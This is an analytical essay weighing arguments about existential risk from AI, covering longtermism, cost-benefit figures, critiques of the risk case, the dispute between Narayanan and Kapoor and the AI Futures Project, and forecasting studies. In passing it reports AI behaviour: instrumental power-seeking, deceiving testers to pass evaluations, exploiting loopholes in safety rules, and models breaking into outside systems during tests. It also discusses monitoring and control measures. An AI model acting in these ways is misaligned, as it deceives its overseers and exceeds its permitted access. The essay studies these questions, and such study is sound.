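| Gradual disempowerment | AI that disobeys its owners | Competition prevents restraint, and institutions neglect people they no longer need |
| Accumulative risk | One decisive event | Damage outpaces repair, and societies don't recover |
| Dangerous knowledge | AI that escapes control | A cheap means of mass destruction exists, and defences come too late |
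| Mediocre AI | AI more capable than people | People keep trusting AI that does worse than the experts it replaced |

Many of the new premises are about people and institutions. This makes them easier to believe for someone who distrusts speculation about machines, but it also means people could make them false through ordinary politics. For example, a treaty would weaken the argument about gradual disempowerment, but it would not make an influence-seeking AI easier to detect.

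Dropping misalignment also makes it harder to explain why AI deserves more attention than engineered pandemics or nuclear weapons. An advocate can still say that AI is dangerous by pointing to risks such as misuse and war between great powers, but Adamczewski notes that these are rarely existential in scale, and that it isn't clear why they are specific to AI rather than common to any important technology.

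## Does the case require caring about the far future?

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped develop it, distinguishes a moderate version from a strong one. Under the moderate version, people should do much more to protect future generations, while under the strong one, protecting them is the key moral priority of our time. Advocates have often argued for AI safety from longtermist premises, so people who reject those premises may think they can reject AI safety too.

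### How future lives entered the argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that safety matters far more than speed in settling space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10²³ people, with ten billion around each of its 10¹³ stars. Every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

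Ten years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the argument without space travel. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

The same reduction would save 80 of the eight billion people alive today. Counting future lives can therefore make even a tiny chance of success look better than any ordinary charity, and the worry about Pascal's mugging is most serious in such cases. The calculation also assumes, as many people don't, that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or has yet to be born.

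### The same case for people alive now

Bostrom's 2003 paper also considered what follows if potential people don't count morally. Extinction would then be bad mainly because each living person would lose about 40 years of life. He thought this made extinction a very important concern but "not completely dominating", roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease.

In 2022, two writers argued that the risk to people alive today is reason enough to care about AI safety. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Neel Nanda wrote that he works full-time on AI safety but doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, and that he cares significantly less about people in the distant future than about people today. A 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime would be enough for him, and he put the chance at 10–20%. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander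 cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052. He wrote that if you are under about 50, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought telling people this would interest them more than asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

Nanda's argument supports the conclusion that the risk is serious and gives people a reason to work on it. It provides weaker support for putting AI safety ahead of other problems. Nanda acknowledges that someone could reasonably accept the argument and still consider climate change or global poverty a bigger problem.

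### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, quantify the case for protecting people alive now. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

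They then propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below nine billion, the expected number of American lives saved is about

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000.

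American agencies value lives by how much people will pay to avoid small risks, or how much extra they demand for dangerous jobs. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million per life, the package is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, leaving $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so their share is worth $517 billion. The package is therefore worth its cost even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

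The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On the cautious assumptions, the package fails the test if the true figure is below 0.077. Also, most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most about $10 billion would go to AI. But that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000.

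Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend no more on reducing risk than ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies. A strongly longtermist government would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't tolerate it. They also argue that the extra spending wouldn't make people much safer, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test. The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these would save hardly anyone alive today. If Americans cared enough about the future to give $5 a year each, that would raise $1.65 billion a year for refuges.

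### How the date changes who is at risk

MacAskill replied to Alexander that a case based on near-term danger is fragile. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined the field because they feared for their own lives might leave it. Progress has sped up instead, but he was right that the date AGI arrives matters more if only living people count.

The table shows how much people alive today would lose in a catastrophe that killed everyone, depending on when it happened. The 94% comes from Shulman and Thornley's projection for Americans. The other figures are rough estimates based on a world life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of just over 30.

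| Catastrophe happens | Share of today's people still alive | Years each of them would lose | Average loss per person alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 40 | 40 years |
| In 10 years | 94% | 35 | 33 years |
| In 40 years | 55% | 22 | 12 years |
| In 80 years | 10% | 6 | 0.6 years |

A 5% chance of catastrophe 10 years from now means an expected loss of 20 months of life for each person alive today. The expected loss falls to 7 months if the same risk is 40 years away, and to 11 days if it is 80 years away. Someone who cares only about people alive now therefore has a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe in the 2030s or the 2060s, but very little reason to prevent one in 2106.

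If the size and age structure of the population stayed the same, people not yet born today would suffer about 18% of the total loss from a catastrophe in 10 years, 70% from one in 40 years and 98% from one in 80 years. But most of these people don't belong to the far future. A woman born in 2060 would be 46 in 2106, and killing her then would be as wrong as killing a 46-year-old now. Ordinary concern for children and grandchildren covers her. Longtermism is needed only to count the people who would never be born because of the catastrophe. Even if AGI is decades away, the case for AI safety therefore only requires people to care about the next two or three generations.

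### Where future people matter most

A measure that is good value for a government can still be a poor choice for a donor. Shulman and Thornley's package would save about five million lives worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 per life. That is cheap by American standards, but the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that a donor could save a life for $4,500, for example by paying for bed nets against malaria.

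Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) made the comparison for AI safety alone. Lifland assumed that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk, so that each life saved would cost

$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375.

This is a twelfth of GiveWell's figure, but Lifland considered the two roughly equal because such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. One commenter guessed that further donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars, which would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500. The cost also rises if the catastrophe is far off. In 80 years, only a tenth of today's people will still be alive, so saving each of them would cost $3,750 even without diminishing returns.

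Counting future people also changes how AI compares with other catastrophes. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%, because survivors could rebuild. He puts the chance that AI does so at 10%. If only humanity's long-term prospects matter, AI is 100 times as important as nuclear war. If only deaths matter, and a nuclear war would kill five billion people and an AI catastrophe eight billion, the expected deaths are 250 million and 800 million, so AI is only about three times as important. On that view, nuclear risk should come first if it is much easier to reduce.

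### When concern for the living favours speed

Leaving out future people can also change which policies look best. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building one to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy whenever

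(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Life expectancy is a poor guide here, since few people would accept a 97% chance of dying now in exchange for a 3% chance of living to 1,400. Bostrom's later models allow for this kind of caution. He leaves the interests of future generations for other work. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

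Even on Bostrom's assumptions, safety research is extremely valuable, because each percentage point removed from the risk adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. His argument does count against long delays, however. If people's yearly chance of dying is constant and they have 40 years left on average, 2.5% of them die each year. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts, say, a 20% risk to about 18%. One percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about six months, compared with more than 10 million years in *Astronomical Waste*. The case for pausing AI for decades therefore depends much more on counting future people than the case for funding research does.

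### Does a high risk make the future worth less?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count, but denies that this makes reducing the risk astronomically valuable. His *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

If existential risk is 0.1% in every century, the expected future is worth nearly a thousand centuries, but if it is 20%, the expected future is worth only four. People who think the risk is high should therefore expect a short future, which makes protecting it less valuable.

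Suppose a project removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the risk is 20%, the project adds two percentage points to the chance of survival. Survival is worth five centuries, including this one, so the project is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, the project adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the project is again worth a tenth of a century. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth at most one century.

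The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century is worth about 1,000 centuries, and the same project is worth 20 centuries. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the idea that risk is high now but will fall sharply, and considers it poorly supported. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) found the arguments for the hypothesis too weak unless they appealed to AI.

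AI does provide some support for it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that nuclear war remains possible for as long as the weapons exist, whereas the arrival of superintelligence may be a danger that humanity has to survive only once. A benign superintelligence might then protect people from the other risks. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. At 10%, with the risk otherwise staying at 20%, the project is worth

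0.02 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5) ≈ 2.1 centuries,

about 20 times as much as in Thorstad's simple model. But one reader asked why the chance should be 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, and at 0.5% the project is worth only 0.2 centuries. So the possibility of lasting safety matters a great deal, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate it.

The case for AI safety based on benefits to people alive now doesn't depend on the value of the far future. Ten years of life for all of humanity would still be an enormous benefit. Thorstad agrees that reducing existential risk may be valuable, but he objects to astronomical estimates of its value.

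### Do present harms have a stronger claim?

The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) objects to longtermism on moral grounds, calling longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of hazards that could kill huge numbers of people soon but would still let humanity flourish later. Bostrom's 2013 paper lends her charge some support by suggesting that the tiniest reduction in existential risk could be worth more than saving a billion lives. Stefan Riedener offers a different reason to put contemporaries first in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*. He argues that caring just as much about people in the far future would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, though he thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

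Neither objection works against Nanda or Shulman and Thornley, because all three worry about the deaths of people alive today. If AI might kill those people within a few decades, preventing that is one way to help the present generation.

A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Malaria is killing children this year, and there is good evidence that bed nets save them, whereas nobody can yet show that AI safety research has saved anyone. Governments can fund both, since $10 billion for AI safety over a decade would cost each American about $3 a year. But a donor with $4,500 has to choose, and there is good evidence only for bed nets that the money will save a life.

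## What does each side say the other assumes?

Crary criticizes longtermists, but Nanda works on AI safety without being one. In many disputes about AI risk, a critic similarly refutes a belief that some people on the other side hold, and the others reply that they never held it. How much the refutation weakens the other side's case depends on who holds the belief and whether their argument needs it.

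### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) systematically reviewed what academics assume when they write about existential risk from AI. In September 2024, they searched the academic journal databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mention AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers.

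Many of these papers treat AI as humanity's rival, and many describe dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or autonomous. They very often give calculated dates and probabilities, and some expect a sudden loss of control. Hardly any discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and the companies that own the data centres. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, and that policymakers needn't give them priority.

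Consciousness is the easiest assumption to check. One paper in the sample defines intelligent machines as sentient ones, and another predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. But Carlsmith's argument requires only AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at some important tasks. Bengio says consciousness may not be necessary for AGI and won't necessarily matter for the danger. A proof that machines can't be conscious would refute the two papers but none of Carlsmith's six premises.

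The complaint about numbers is fairer. Bareis and colleagues argue that a calculated probability makes a guess look objective and gives its author the standing of an expert. Carlsmith's 5% can give that impression to readers who don't know how widely his own totals varied. But the case for AI safety doesn't need precise figures, and leaving them out doesn't remove the guesswork. Anyone who calls a scenario implausible is also estimating a probability, and readers can't tell whether that means one in ten or one in a million.

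The finding about social conditions depends heavily on which papers were in the sample. The search covered only journal articles, so it excluded Carlsmith's report, Bostrom's book and Christiano's posts. Christiano's stories are largely about companies and governments that keep delegating to AI because stopping would hurt them too much, and the argument about gradual disempowerment concerns jobs, taxes and votes. Bareis and colleagues chose indexed journals because they expected peer review to guarantee good arguments. They admit that this misses some views and remark that critics seem to publish elsewhere, but many of the leading proponents do too.

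Even for the 81 papers, the review uses words instead of counts to describe how common each assumption is. The review is good evidence that weak arguments about AI risk get through peer review, but it can't show that the case as a whole relies on them.

The review also wrongly lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among those who have moved existential risk to the centre of American policy. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" (quoted in Farrell and Shalizi, 2026, *AI as Social Technology*). He also names "existential risk" there as one of the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society. He expects AI to be extremely powerful, as many AI safety advocates do, but draws the opposite conclusion.

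Farrell and Shalizi complain that writers on AGI treat it as an alkahest, the universal solvent alchemists sought, which will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Andreessen hopes for something like this. The AI Futures Project comes close to assuming it, since it expects companies with superintelligence to get past remaining bottlenecks by, for example, influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. But Christiano's first story depends on nearly the opposite, because its institutions keep running for years.

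### Premises, movements and individual writers

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski set out six premises that he thought led to the fear of superintelligence:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible besides the human kind.
4. Some of them could be far more intelligent than people.
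5. A machine could think at the speed of a computer.
6. It could redesign itself to become more intelligent.

The six premises fairly summarize how an intelligence explosion might happen, but the case for AI safety doesn't need all of them. Neither Christiano's stories nor Byrnes's sudden takeoff depends on the sixth. The premises imply only that very intelligent machines might arrive quickly. Someone could accept all six and still expect the machines to be friendly, so the case for AI safety also needs a premise explaining why they might not be.

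One of Cegłowski's objections is that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations. That may be true, but complex motives can still be bad. Another is that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have little hope of getting a superintelligence's morality right at the first attempt. This is a good reason to doubt that safety research will succeed, but not much of a reason to think the danger is small.

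Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the worry to a set of movements rather than a set of premises. In a 2024 paper, they call these movements the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four look forward to technology that lets people overcome the limits of human biology. The paper describes how the movements shaped the discussion of existential risk, and its subtitle links the promise of AGI to eugenics.

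This description fits some proponents well, such as Bostrom, a longtime transhumanist whose 2002 definition of existential risk covered a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as well as extinction. It fits others badly, such as Bengio, who argues partly from human rights and democracy. The seven movements also include people who want superintelligence as soon as possible, so belonging to them tells us little about whether someone fears AI. Discrediting all seven would not change Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which depends only on a risk to Americans alive today and a government willing to pay to reduce it.

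Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes more specific claims about individual writers, though he acknowledges that the field is not uniform. He says there is no reason to believe that software built to pursue a set goal would, by itself, make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom and Carlsmith would agree. They argue that an AI might seek power as a means to some other goal, because power helps with almost any goal, much as a company that wants to sell soap may try to corner the market in palm oil. Thorstad disputes whether AI would do this. Grba's point doesn't refute the argument, which doesn't assume that AI would value power for its own sake.

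Grba also says that Russell assumes human interests are universal and free of conflict. Russell's *Human Compatible* does discuss what a machine should do when people want different things, though Grba may well be right that the book understates the problem. If so, Russell's remedy may not work, but the danger is no smaller, because AI would be even harder to align with what people want.

Grba doubts whether computers can emulate human intelligence. Nobody has settled that question, but a machine doesn't have to think as people do to outperform them. AI has already found mathematical proofs that experts couldn't, whether or not it thinks as they do.

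### A misreading with a good objection inside it

Some people who misdescribe the other side's assumptions still have a point. In 2014, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore criticised a familiar kind of thought experiment, in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He said that people who use such examples assume a particular AI architecture. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), Kaj Sotala recalled that he didn't understand this criticism at first, because he and others knew they weren't assuming any particular architecture.

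After long discussions, Sotala decided that Loosemore had made an important point. An AI that could outwit humanity would need a sophisticated grasp of concepts, and its developers would have tested simpler versions along the way. Anyone who says that it would still misunderstand "pleasure" so badly should explain how developers would come to build such a machine, and saying that the story assumes no architecture doesn't explain that.

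Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser in their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They conclude that no system without common sense would get as far as making important decisions.

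This argument is strong when applied to AI that misunderstands its instructions, but weaker for AI that understands them and doesn't care, like the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. Such a system might pass the early tests because it knew what the testers wanted to see. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility and call deception an engineering problem that developers can address partly by using AI to detect it.

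The objection also assumes that companies test carefully. The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an update. Its owners took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it to check facts. So even after a very public failure, a company may not redesign a product as thoroughly as the robot's owners would.

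### Bengio's thirteen groups

Bengio has written one of the longest lists of what sceptics believe. He answers thirteen groups, starting with people who think AGI is impossible and ending with people who dismiss the risk because nobody can quantify it reliably. He mentions that he has often debated LeCun, but seldom says who holds which view.

Bengio describes these as arguments for a "no worry" conclusion, but that label fits only some of them. The first five groups doubt that AGI is a danger because they think, respectively, that it is impossible or centuries away, that it is decades away, that it will never become superintelligent, that it will be kind, or that companies and existing laws will keep it well behaved. Several of the others object to the proposed remedies. Someone who thinks that treaties never work, or that it is too late to regulate AI, could be more frightened than Bengio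 is. Refuting that person's argument matters a great deal for policy, but it does not show that the risk is serious.

Bengio's replies are better when they address a specific premise. In reply to people who trust companies to build safe AI, he describes an AI with a goal and a written safety rule. If the AI can easily reach the goal without breaking the rule under any interpretation, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and such a search tends to find loopholes, as lawyers do when they increase a company's profits within the letter of the law. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but they may not get many chances to correct the rules for a superintelligence.

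That is a good answer to someone who thinks rules are enough, but a less complete one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to keep AI from getting the power to exploit a loophole. Their essay appeared nine months after Bengio's catalogue, and none of the catalogue's thirteen groups describes them well. They expect AI to transform the economy, support safety regulation, and don't claim that catastrophic misalignment is impossible.

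### Two descriptions of each other

Narayanan and Kapoor say the people they disagree with hold a "superintelligence view", in which AI resembles a separate species, nobody can keep very capable AI from gaining power, and safety therefore depends on aligning it. They think this view leads to policies that concentrate AI in a few companies, because a few are easier to monitor than thousands.

Ngo does compare AI with a species, as does Carlsmith in his shortest argument, but the argument about gradual disempowerment doesn't use the comparison. The claim about alignment is too simple. The AI Futures Project also wants controls that don't depend on alignment, at least while AI is near human level, and in its scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. Nielsen doubts that alignment should be the goal at all.

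The claim about concentration is the least accurate. The AI Futures Project calls it a strawman to suggest that safety groups want to ban open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone. It expects companies to reach dangerous abilities first and would focus on those companies. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a licence only rich companies can afford could leave fewer companies in the market, even if nobody intended that.

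The AI Futures Project attributed six theses to Narayanan and Kapoor in return. One is that people shouldn't prepare for distant risks. The table compares the other five with what Narayanan and Kapoor have written.

| Thesis ascribed to them | What they wrote | Is the description fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly. | People and organisations take decades to adapt, and safety slows adoption further where mistakes are costly. | Mostly, but the reply concentrates on safety and says less about organisations. |
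| AI progress has strict speed limits. | The main limits are on applications and their effects. Progress in methods could speed up a great deal. | Only partly |
| Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. | It is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, but AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. | Yes, if one adds the second half |
| Control is enough without alignment. | Control without alignment is possible and doesn't seem particularly hard. | Yes |
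| Policymakers can give speculative risks low priority. | Catastrophic misalignment is the most speculative risk, and policy should aim to reduce uncertainty. | Partly; the group says this is its interpretation. |

In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say the reply mostly talks past them because it misidentifies the main points of disagreement. The table suggests this is only half right, since the reply accurately describes two of their most important views and then disagrees with them.

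**Diffusion.** The two sides disagree even about how people use AI now, and the figures they both cite are old. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing their notes. About 12% of the doctors surveyed asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

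More recent figures might not settle the dispute, because the two sides focus on different users of AI. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly, and it could still happen if most hospitals and factories took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect gradual effects on the economy, but it offers much weaker protection against a takeover that starts inside an AI company.

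The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss. They argue in the guide that an AI can't overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. A drug still needs trials, for example, however clever its inventor. They also wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, which looks doubtful now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic. But their argument about outside obstacles doesn't depend on that claim.

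In their essay, they also misjudge the other side by contrasting a gradual increase in automation with a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase will be gradual and says its model has no discontinuities. The two sides disagree about how steep the increase will be.

The response *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It still says that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow work on defences. So someone can reject their central claim and want much the same policies.

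**Superintelligence.** Narayanan and Kapoor say that no single scale can measure intelligence. The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper by Garfinkel and others that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has no single definition either, since a long, thin snake is larger than a person in one sense and smaller in another. But a jumbo jet is larger than both. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

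The joke is a good answer to the point about definitions, but Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that there is no reason to think evolution stopped at the highest possible ability. The guide calls this a misreading, because Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, including AI, as part of human ability and were not talking about the limits of the brain.

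This correction makes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim easier to defend but less reassuring. If a team may use the AI it is competing with, it can do at least as well as the AI by copying its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. A player who does so keeps up with the computer without controlling the game. To show that people will stay in control, they would have to show that people can still judge the AI's advice.

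**Control.** Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways companies can limit what AI can do, such as auditing it, monitoring it, giving it access only to what a task requires, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. The AI Futures Project compares this to ordinary computer security, which works against ordinary criminals, and says that an intelligence agency with such security still has to worry about far more capable enemies who may already be among its employees.

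But the group concedes that such controls might work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. So the two sides disagree about control mostly because they disagree about superintelligence. Controls may well be enough if AI will be only slightly more capable than people who use AI, but probably not if it will be far more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could tell us whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. They say the chance of nuclear war is different because no amount of observation will settle it in advance.

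The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters are just as unsure about nuclear war, and that someone with perfect foresight would put each risk at either 0% or 100%. It also notes that in early March 2020, some people considered a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because the virus hadn't yet spread widely outside China. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ignore speculative risks, because a 2% chance of disaster is the same size whether the doubt comes from poor measurements or from an unpredictable world.

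The distinction can still help people decide what to do first. When measurements can settle a question in time, it makes sense to fund them before funding expensive protection. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks, so on this point their position is closer to Chappell's than the thesis ascribed to them suggests.

### Arguing from a weak claim

Critics also accuse proponents of saying, when challenged, that even a 10% risk deserves attention, and then calling for measures that would make sense only if doom were nearly certain.

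Proponents can seem to change position partly because different people are making the claims, as when one puts the risk at 5% and another demands a worldwide ban. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%, whereas Carlsmith began at 5%. Bengio answers the charge of Pascal's wager with a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance.

A person can also argue honestly from a lower estimate of the risk than their own. Someone who thinks the risk is 90% may know that the audience will accept only 10%, and show that 10% is enough to justify safety research. This is good practice because the conclusion then requires a weaker assumption.

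Defending only a 10% risk becomes misleading if the same person then asks for something that 10% doesn't justify. Suppose a long ban on advanced AI would remove a quarter of the risk. It would lower a 90% risk by 22.5 percentage points, but a 10% risk by only 2.5. It would delay cancer treatments and other benefits equally in both cases. An advocate who has defended only the 10% figure still has to show that 2.5 percentage points are worth the delay, which they may well be.

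Narayanan and Kapoor are open to the same charge. In the guide, they describe their core thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. The thesis is that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so there are many chances to influence what happens. Few people would object to most of this. But their case against drastic policies depends on two much stronger claims: that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, and that control without alignment isn't particularly hard.

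Even the weak claim has exceptions. The OpenAI and Claude models that broke into outside organisations' systems did so during tests. If testing counts as deployment, the thesis is still true, but it gives less support to the idea that policy can focus on what happens after companies release their products.

### Why motives don't settle a premise

Both sides also attribute the other's beliefs to self-interest. Bareis and colleagues say that powerful companies promote the story of AGI to raise their own value, and suggest asking whether an author stands to gain from drawing attention to AI. Bengio says that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and corporate lobbies who would profit in the short term. Grba even questions the psychological maturity of people in computer science, partly because so many of them like science fiction.

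Cegłowski gave the most careful defence of judging ideas by the people who hold them. He argued that if people in robes and beads, living in a remote compound, presented you with an argument you couldn't refute, you would still be right to suspect a cult. Clever people can talk themselves into almost anything, so a group's behaviour is some evidence about its ideas.

How much evidence it provides can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose you put the chance that AI is dangerous at 10%, and then the head of an AI company warns that it is. You think the chance of hearing such a warning is 80% if AI is dangerous and 40% if it isn't. Your estimate should rise to

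(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.18, or 18%.

Now you learn that the warning was advertising, and that the executive would have given it with a probability of 80% either way. The warning is therefore no longer evidence, and your estimate should go back to 10%. It shouldn't go any lower, because the executive's motive doesn't affect your original reasons for that figure.

Defending people's motives achieves just as little. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls explaining either side's views by self-interest "too glib". Many prominent people who worry about AI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. He concludes that the two sides sincerely disagree about underlying assumptions. Most of them probably are sincere, but that isn't evidence that they're right, since members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult were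 sincere too.

Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment, so outsiders have to rely partly on what Anthropic and METR say about it. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask what each would gain by overstating or understating the acceleration. But Carlsmith's premises and Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments are public, and anyone can examine them without knowing the writers' motives.

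## Do the two sides in fact disagree about timelines?

People who disagree about the danger of AI can still expect AGI at about the same time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) names Yann LeCun as an expert who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, and LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. Some members of the AI Futures Project, who want the industry to pause, give dates close to his. Better forecasts might therefore not settle much of the dispute, as they could if only the worried side expected AGI soon.

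Dates like these used to sound radical. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses this example in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025) to show how far the debate has moved. Well-known sceptics who reject forecasts of two or three years now often give dates within one or two decades. If they are right and human-level AI arrives in 2040, governments have fourteen years to prepare, less time than some treaties take.

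But a few prominent sceptics aren't a representative sample, and some people still expect AGI to take much longer. To find out whether timelines explain the dispute, researchers have to ask the same people when they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it will be.

### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt to find out took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarises it, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is the full report. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were concerned experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy,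 which paid for the project.

For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement that remained.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
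|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap in the first row hardly closed, and not all of the change came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

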